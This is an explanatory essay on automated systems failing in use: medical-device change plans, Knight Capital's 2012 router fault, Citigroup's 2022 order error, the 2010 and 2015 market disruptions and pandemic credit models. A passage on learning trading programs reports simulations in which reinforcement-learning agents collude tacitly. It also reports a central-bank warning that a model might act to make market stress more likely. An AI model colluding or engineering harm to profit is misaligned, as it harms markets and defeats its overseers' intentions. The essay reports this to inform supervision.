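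In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits with its application for the device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the approved plan without applying again. The device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan will generally need a new application.

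An imaginary navigation system that outlines arteries on head scans might have a plan that allows its maker to retrain the software for new scanner models. The maker would have to test each new version on 500 scans kept out of training, and could release it only if the average error was below one millimetre and no worse than before. By approving these conditions, the FDA would agree in advance on what counts as good enough, without having seen the new software.

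The protection depends on the test. If only five of the 500 scans came from patients with earlier sinus surgery, the new version could place their arteries three millimetres further from the true position and add only 0.03 millimetres to the average error. A plan that set a separate limit for those patients would catch the problem, provided somebody had thought of them and included enough of their scans. The rabbit experiment also suggests that an average taken over stored scans or recordings may improve while the system becomes less safe in use. A plan for software that controls instruments should therefore require tests in which the software has to respond to the results of its own movements.

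These plans also cover only changes that the maker makes. A different endoscope changes the pictures the software receives, but buying one doesn't trigger the tests in the plan because the software itself hasn't been updated. The maker could retrain the software for the new endoscope under a suitable plan, but somebody would first have to discover that it was performing badly. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon provided the correct phase for comparison. A hospital would need an equivalent check, such as comparing the software's output with a surgeon's judgement in the first operations after any change of equipment.

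## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software in an unplanned state

In late July 2012, technicians at the American broker Knight Capital installed new order-handling software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. When the stock market opened on 1 August, that server began making trades that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss came from an unplanned combination of old and new instructions. Programmers had written every instruction the server followed, so distribution shift played no part.

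The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, investigated and set out what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How the router came to misread its orders

An order router selects where to send a customer's order. A company's shares trade on several exchanges and other venues, and any one venue may have too few on offer to fill the order. Knight's router, SMARS, received a "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders until it had filled the parent. SMARS handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed American shares.

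Such a router needs a running count of the shares traded so that it stops at the right point. An old function called Power Peg kept one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no marker that told the router which function to run. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, so nobody noticed that "yes" would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

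Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the order arrives with the flag set to "yes". On a correct server, the flag starts the new code. SMARS might send child orders for 300 shares to one venue and 200 to another, and it sends no more once both are filled.

On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg. If the customer has ordered, say, 500 shares, Power Peg sends a child order for 100, and when that trades, it sends another. After five trades, the customer has all 500 shares, and another part of Knight's system records the order as complete. But SMARS does not receive this information and Power Peg no longer has its counter, so the server keeps sending orders. Knight has to pay for the extra shares.

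Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code. In about 45 minutes they produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

### Ninety-seven e-mails and a failed repair

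Knight's systems had produced evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, orders for early trading triggered automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees received 97 of them before the opening. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

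Knight also had no procedure for a serious incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

The staff went back to the earlier version of the software, which had been safe only because no order carried the flag that started Power Peg. Orders now carried that flag. Returning to an earlier version is a common remedy when new software misbehaves, and it probably looked like the cautious choice.

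### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had limits, but none of them could stop this trading. One limit rejected orders priced more than 9.5 per cent from the best market price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening, and it would not have caught a stream of orders at ordinary prices. The trades averaged about a hundred shares each, so most would have looked normal on their own.

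The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at a steady rate they would have passed the limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened, gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Elsewhere in the firm, one group's strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

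### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The failure combined three mistakes familiar to programmers. Unused code ran by accident, moving a function had broken code that depended on it, and an installation missed a machine. The SEC points out that a simple second check of the installation, a retest in 2005 or proper monitoring of the e-mails could have prevented the event.

The combination of mistakes was harder to foresee than any single one. The failure required all of them, and they dated from 2003, 2005 and 2012. If the counter had still been in place, the eighth server would have run the wrong code but stopped after 500 shares. If Knight had used a new flag, Power Peg would have stayed dormant. An engineer listing hazards in July 2012 could reasonably have included a missed server without guessing that it would cause millions of trades.

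Knight had also had a more general warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automatic price quotes based on it, costing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems. The criticism is fair, because a fix for the quoting system could not protect against a fault in the router.

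A limit on total exposure, the amount a firm has at risk, would have stopped the trading without anyone having to identify the cause. If Knight's systems had blocked new orders once unwanted positions reached a hypothetical $100 million, trading would have stopped after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same share of its positions' value as it actually did, the loss would have been about $7 million. The same reasoning applies to a reactor that shuts down at a set power level, whatever caused the power to rise.

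Somebody still has to specify what the limit measures. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, so its net position was only about $350 million, while its gross position was $6.65 billion. A limit on the net position would have counted only about a twentieth of the gross. The limit also has to count orders that have not yet traded, or a burst of them can carry the firm past it. It can't be very low, because Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, and a tight limit might have halted its ordinary business on a busy day.

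### The American and European rules

The United States already required such limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers firms that trade directly on an exchange and those that give customers access to one. Their controls must prevent orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must also catch duplicate orders and orders of an abnormal price or size.

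The rule does not set the thresholds. SEC staff guidance from 2014, which the legal news site Mondaq summarises, leaves them to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". This discretion is hard to avoid, since a sensible limit for a large broker would be useless for a small one, but it means a firm can formally comply with the rule while setting a limit too high to help.

Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule. The review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. A review limited to existing controls cannot find missing ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

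The European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to set maximum values and volumes for orders, acceptable price ranges and a maximum number of messages. Firms must block orders that could breach their own risk limits. They must also have a throttle, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. A throttle would have suited Knight's failure well, because it counts repeated executions whatever their cause.

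The regulation also requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw them. ESMA suggests that a firm with a unified system could use one button, with gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market.

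### What a kill function leaves behind

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If a firm has bought 6,000 of the 10,000 shares it ordered, the kill function cancels the remaining 4,000 and the firm still owns 6,000. If the firm meant to balance that purchase by selling something else, the function may cancel the sell order too, leaving the firm with more risk than it planned to hold.

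A kill function used at the end of Knight's 45 minutes would have left it with the whole $6.65 billion in positions. If every price had then moved one per cent against Knight, it would have lost about another $66 million. Its own trading had also distorted the prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than ten per cent. A firm that has pushed a price up by buying tends to get less when it sells, especially if it sells quickly.

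The European Commission therefore requires separate arrangements for managing leftover positions and for shutting down a trading program without causing disorder. Shutting down the program matters as much as cancelling its orders, because Power Peg would have sent new ones. Somebody must also decide to act. Knight's staff could see at the opening that something was badly wrong, but they kept looking for the cause. They needed an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, or a limit that disconnected the system automatically.

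### Citigroup's basket trade of May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, when a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a set of shares traded together to match an index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

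The trader checked one field that should have shown the value. Its price feed was unavailable, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value. A window then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and let the trader override all the non-absolute ones at once. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

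Several layers of automatic control then removed most of the basket.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by absolute limits on single orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order and 24 times the intended one. An index of European shares fell just over four per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. It did not sell more partly because the trading program was spreading the orders over the day to get an average price, though nobody had intended this as a safeguard.

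The main absolute limit was $2 billion per order, and the orders averaged less than $1.3 billion. A basket of 349 orders could have totalled nearly $700 billion without breaching that limit. Citigroup had no absolute limit on the whole basket in London, though its New York desk had had one since 2013, by then set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. The warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island had similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

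The FCA's conclusion seems right for this error, though a $4 billion limit would pass a basket almost 70 times the size the trader intended. London had a $100 million warning limit on the whole basket, but because market data were missing, it produced a message that the value could not be found. An absolute limit should block the trade when the system cannot calculate its value, just as the safety logic at Forsmark treated a channel without power as a danger signal. A false stop does much less harm here than it did at Forsmark, because a basket that has not started trading can usually wait.

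Another control in Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the figure from 5 to 15 per cent. They did not review it again until after the incident, so a limit suited to unusual conditions stayed in force after those conditions had passed.

People monitoring the trades did not catch the error either. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Staff on that desk were phoning around the firm and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part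 of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Limits of this kind are now common, and supervisors mostly complain about how firms set and maintain them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the firm.

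The weaknesses were in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them, some compliance staff did not understand them well, and some firms lacked formal procedures for installing new trading programs. Some tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make the improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covered only ten firms and relied heavily on their self-assessments, and Knight had found itself compliant in the same kind of document.

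European supervisors were somewhat more critical. They ran a joint check in 2024 because of the market fall that followed Citigroup's error. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Its non-binding guidance says that traders must not be able to override an absolute limit. For ordinary warnings, it recommends that traders have to actively dismiss them, for example by re-entering the order. The Citigroup trader might have noticed the wrong field if required to retype the order.

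ESMA also expects firms to add up child orders and compare the total with the parent order to prevent loops. For the 500-share order, such a check would have blocked the sixth child order. It would need to run separately from the code that produces the orders, because programmers had unknowingly disabled a similar check built into Power Peg.

*Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 report by FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists similar failings. Some firms set thresholds at unreasonable levels, or had no adequate procedure for reversing a temporary change, the mistake Citigroup made with its 15 per cent setting. Others relied on several separate controls without considering them together.

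Machine learning makes it more important to maintain these limits. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks and generative AI to produce the signals that older trading programs act on, often with no person in between. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change in a model's behaviour. An exposure limit still works after such a change because it depends only on the resulting orders and positions, but a firm may need to recalibrate it if it was set for the model's earlier behaviour.

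## The market disruptions of May 2010 and August 2015

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within half an hour. Investigators found no error comparable to the faulty installation that caused Knight's losses in 2012. Most of the trading programs followed their owners' instructions, but their responses to one another drove prices down. Economists call this endogenous risk because the participants' own reactions create it.

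The main official account of the May 2010 disruption is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, published that September.

### A selling program tied to volume

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, less than the company planned to sell.

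According to the joint report, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

A volume rule uses trading volume to estimate demand, much as the operators at Three Mile Island used the pressuriser level to estimate the water in the reactor. The rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. But trading firms can also pass the same contract back and forth, which raises the volume without adding anyone who wants to keep it.

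The program's own sales can increase the trading volume that determines how much it sells next. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume. Suppose also that each contract it sells changes hands the same number of times within the minute, counting the first sale.

| Minute | Program's sales if each contract changes hands once | Five times | Twelve times |
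|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

In the last column, the first 900 contracts produce 10,800 trades. The other 10,000 bring the volume to 20,800, and 9 per cent of that is 1,872. Sales level off if each contract changes hands eleven times or fewer, because each sale then causes less than one further sale (11 × 0.09 = 0.99). At twelve times, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. The program's owner cannot control how often contracts change hands, because that depends on the other firms.

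### How the buyers disappeared

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They normally don't hold large positions for long. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them while the program was still selling. Then they began trading mostly with one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

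By 2:45 the remaining buy orders for the E-mini were worth about $58 million, less than one per cent of the morning's level. Its price had fallen more than five per cent in four and a half minutes. Other firms had been buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares, which pushed share prices down too.

Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing is a sensible safe state for a single firm, but when many firms paused together, they removed the buyers that everyone else depended on. Their staff had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with less generous prices, and others stayed out of the market.

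Exchanges required some dealers to quote prices at all times. Dealers who did not want to trade met this requirement with "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000 that they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to trade at any available price now reached these quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, an example that *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats from earlier work. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before.

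The rule requiring continuous quotes set no limit on how far a quote could be from the market price, a gap its drafters could have found by reading it. The simultaneous pauses were harder to foresee because each firm's rule made sense by itself, and no firm could have tested its own program against the rest. Aldrich and colleagues point out that even researchers studying the crash afterwards could not see the programs' specifications.

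### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which instruct a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. Stop Logic paused trading if pending stop orders would move the price by more than six index points, about half a per cent.

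Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction that set a common price for the collected orders. Prices steadied and began to rise, although the selling program continued until about 2:51.

The exchange had designed the pause for stop orders, not for a volume loop, but it could take effect without anyone knowing why prices were falling. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses in all share markets. But the pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed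 began to label these reports as late. The researchers suggest, as a preliminary idea, that the label may have helped traders to return. The pause remains the simpler explanation, since it gave buyers time to enter orders just before the price turned.

### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the firm's statement that its 75,000 contracts were about one per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. That comparison is not very informative, because much of the volume was contracts passing between intermediaries. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, and if nobody else had behaved differently, these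 sales and purchases would have roughly balanced.

Sources disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data firm Nanex thought the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and holdings, and classed sixteen very active ones as high-frequency traders. These sixteen together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, so the intermediaries could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

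The researchers then compared how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three earlier days and during the crash. They found no significant change in this pattern while prices fell, although the pattern for slower intermediaries did change. This suggests that the fastest programs were working as usual in a market that could no longer absorb their trades. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile.

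This work supports the official account but doesn't independently confirm it, because the regulators had relied partly on its preliminary analysis. It also covers only completed trades, so it cannot show the effect of cancelled orders, which were the subject of a later criminal case.

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London. He used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at least three price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that others saw the orders but almost nobody could buy from them. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, called spoofing, is illegal in the United States. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) explains that the purpose is to make others sell, because traders and their programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price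 will fall.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a civil order required him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he placed 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders on 6 May and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in identifying other offenders (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

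Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined the E-mini's full order book, including orders that never traded, and found almost no relationship between orders as far from the market price as his and later price changes. They think the official account is enough to explain the crash, though they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to his orders. Sarao also cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, which makes him less likely to have been the immediate trigger. His guilt does not show that he caused the crash, because spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows. At most, he probably made an already weak market somewhat weaker.

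### Price bands and market-wide halts

The United States already had a market-wide trading halt in 2010, but the fall on May 6 did not trigger it. The first threshold was a ten per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the lowest reading in slides by SEC and CFTC (2010) staff was a fall of 9.16 per cent. Even a ten per cent fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in individual shares after sharp moves, but other exchanges kept trading them. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records a suspicion that orders had gone to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers.

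Regulators therefore wanted rules that applied on every exchange at once. A trial of pauses for individual shares began in June 2010, and later that year the SEC banned stub quotes. In 2013 the trial was replaced by a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a price band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares in large companies, the band is normally five per cent either way. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. Under this rule, the one-cent trades in Accenture could not have happened. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops on all exchanges for five minutes.

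The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in a day. The system only limits how fast the price falls, which gives buyers time to appear. New rules for market-wide halts also took effect in 2013. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. Falls of 7 per cent stopped trading four times in March 2020.

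### 24 August 2015

The new rules were first seriously tested on Monday, 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia and Europe. Before American share trading opened at 9:30, the E-mini had dropped to five per cent below Friday's close, the lowest price allowed overnight, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down by more than five per cent.

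The price-band system halted trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's breakdown of 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, about three each, and 220 in other securities. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of shares and themselves trade like a share.

Dealers keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund and selling the underlying shares when the fund is cheaper, and doing the opposite when it is more expensive. To do this, they need current prices for the shares and a way to trade them. That morning, the NYSE's safeguards delayed trading in nearly half of the underlying shares past the opening.

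A hypothetical fund worth $100 on Friday holds $1 of each of 100 stocks. On Monday, 50 of them open six per cent lower and the other 50 have not yet opened. If a dealer uses Friday's prices for the unopened stocks, he values the fund at $97. If those stocks also fall by six per cent, the fund is worth $94, and if they fall by 18 per cent, it is worth $88. A cautious dealer may offer only $87, and anyone who has to sell immediately must accept it. The fund's price then drops to the bottom of its permitted range and trading halts.

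A halt in one security can make others harder to price. A dealer who has bought one fund often sells a similar fund or E-minis to balance the risk, and can't do so while they are halted or stuck at a limit. Delayed openings also distorted the index used to trigger the market-wide halt, because its calculation uses the last known price of any share that has not opened. The index therefore understated the fall, and its measured decline never reached the seven per cent needed to trigger the halt.

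Late openings do not fully explain the disruption, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Most of the market kept working, and about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halt. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, made a similar point about the rest of the day, though their employer, BlackRock, sells such products.

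One fund industry representative said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* that the five-minute halts were sometimes too short for the underlying market to settle, so thinly traded funds reopened and halted again almost immediately. In May 2010, a five-second halt had apparently been enough because the E-mini trades in one place and buyers could value it. A longer pause in a fund helps only if its holdings are trading during the pause.

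The exchanges changed the rules over the next few years. Trading in a halted security now resumes elsewhere only after its main exchange has reopened it with an auction. If the orders do not balance within a set price range, the exchange extends the halt and widens the range. The NYSE also scrapped a rule that had let it open shares on turbulent days without first publishing expected prices, and made it easier to open them electronically. These changes address the specific failures of 2015, which regulators identified by studying what had happened.

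### Trading programs that learn

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which followed rules people had written, programs that learn can develop ways of responding to one another that nobody specified. The evidence for this so far comes mainly from simulations.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which reinforcement learning programs traded with inside knowledge of an asset's value. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level. When prices contained little random noise, each program learned to hold back as long as the price was consistent with the others doing the same. When there was a lot of noise, the programs reached a similar result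 through faulty learning. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money by bad luck, and a program that had dropped the strategy did not try it again often enough to discover its mistake.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Traders herd when they copy others and ignore their own information. The models relied on their own information more than the human participants had, which suggests that they herd less. But they could be led to follow the crowd when explicitly told to maximise profit. A small change in the instructions can therefore alter how a whole group of agents behaves, and firms have no reason to show one another their instructions.

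The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. These were assessments of future risk. The two experiments used no real money, and real markets contain many kinds of trader, who may disrupt a pattern that is stable in a simulation.

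Price bands and trading halts would help against sudden simultaneous selling, whatever kind of program caused it. They would not detect the collusion in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's experiment, because programs that trade too cautiously move prices less than they should. To find that collusion, supervisors would have to compare the profits and trading patterns of several firms over time, which no single firm can do.

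## Lending models during the pandemic

Lenders in 2020 had no warning like the one traders got in 2010, when trading programs drove prices down and traders could see within minutes that something was wrong. The lenders' models kept producing scores that looked ordinary, and data on missed payments, which would normally have exposed an error, had become misleading. In the United States, unemployment was high while recorded arrears on consumer loans were low and falling, according to the New York Fed's *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021).

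### From repayment records to a decision

A lender builds a credit model from old loans whose outcomes it knows. For each borrower, it takes the facts available when the loan was made, such as earlier missed payments, total debt and the share of card limits in use. It labels each borrower by whether they later defaulted, which often means falling at least 90 days behind within two years. Training finds the combination of facts that best separates borrowers who defaulted from those who did not, and the model then estimates each new applicant's probability of default.

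Lenders use a few fixed rules to turn a borrower's probability of default into a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 10 per cent and expects to lose 60 per cent of the money when a borrower defaults. On a loan of £1,000, the expected loss is £12 for an applicant with a 2 per cent probability and £48 for one with 8 per cent. The lender approves both and charges the second at least £36 more. If it also caps the expected loss at £50 per customer, the first can borrow about £4,170 and the second about £1,040.

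A credit score ranks borrowers but does not give their probability of default. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) points out that scores therefore cannot forecast a change in the overall default rate. The study's own model produced probabilities, but defaults at the height of the Great Recession were still somewhat higher than it predicted.

### What a missed payment meant in 2020

The CARES Act of March 2020 let homeowners with federally backed mortgages suspend payments for up to a year without penalty. The government also paused payments on the student loans it held. According to *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021), if a loan was current (up to date) when the pause began, lenders had to keep reporting it as current to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile borrowers' records. But the New York Fed's *What Happens during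 Mortgage Forbearance* (2021) found that many overdue mortgages were also reported as current, some without any evidence of payment.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 borrowers are unable to pay. Normally 80 of them have a missed payment on record, and the other 20 keep up for a while by borrowing elsewhere. Payment holidays hide 60 of those missed payments, leaving 20 on record. Another 20 borrowers can pay but forget a payment, with or without payment holidays.

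| | Normal year | With payment holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to pay, missed payment on record | 80 | 20 |
| Unable to pay, clean record | 20 | 80 |
| Able to pay, missed payment on record | 20 | 20 |
| Able to pay, clean record | 880 | 880 |
| Share unable to pay among those with a missed payment | 80% | 50% |
| Share unable to pay among those with a clean record | 2.2% | 8.3% |

A model trained on the normal year assigns a 2.2 per cent risk to borrowers with a clean record, when their true risk is nearly four times as high. It also overestimates the risk of borrowers who merely forgot to pay. Retraining on the new data would not help, because recorded missed payments have fallen from 100 to 40 while just as many people are unable to pay. If unemployment rose at the same time, the retrained model could even learn that job losses do not make missed payments more likely.

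Lenders could not reliably count every payment holiday as a default, because a third of American mortgage borrowers who took one used it for only a month or two, and some kept paying throughout. A credit record marked "current" did not distinguish between these cases. Better information was available in reports to investors, where the companies that collect mortgage payments showed these loans as overdue, but those reports did not affect borrowers' credit histories.

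### Scores rose while people lost their jobs

About 13 per cent of American mortgage borrowers took a payment holiday during the first year of the pandemic, according to the New York Fed. Their credit scores rose by 14 points on average, compared with 7 points for borrowers who never took one. Subprime mortgage borrowers, those with scores below 620, gained 57 points.

In March 2021, more than 70 per cent of the borrowers still on a payment holiday were paying nothing. These non-paying borrowers made up 2.9 per cent of all mortgage borrowers, while official records showed only 0.9 per cent in serious arrears. If they had all defaulted, the serious arrears rate would have been 3.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent before the pandemic. The New York Fed did not expect them all to default, and many could sell because house prices were high. On the pessimistic assumption that they all would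 default, the records showed only about a quarter of the borrowers in trouble, much as in the invented example.

Economists disagree about how far payment holidays explain the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, consider them the main cause. The Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (2021) instead emphasises that people were using less of their card limits. The difference matters to a lender because paying down a card makes a borrower safer, at least for the moment, but a borrower is no safer just because an overdue loan is no longer reported as overdue. Both causes probably contributed, though payment holidays cannot explain why scores also rose for people who didn't have them.

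Lenders do not seem to have trusted the higher scores at first. Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of credit applications fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores. That caution limited bad loans, but it must also have excluded some people who would have repaid, and nobody can count them because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

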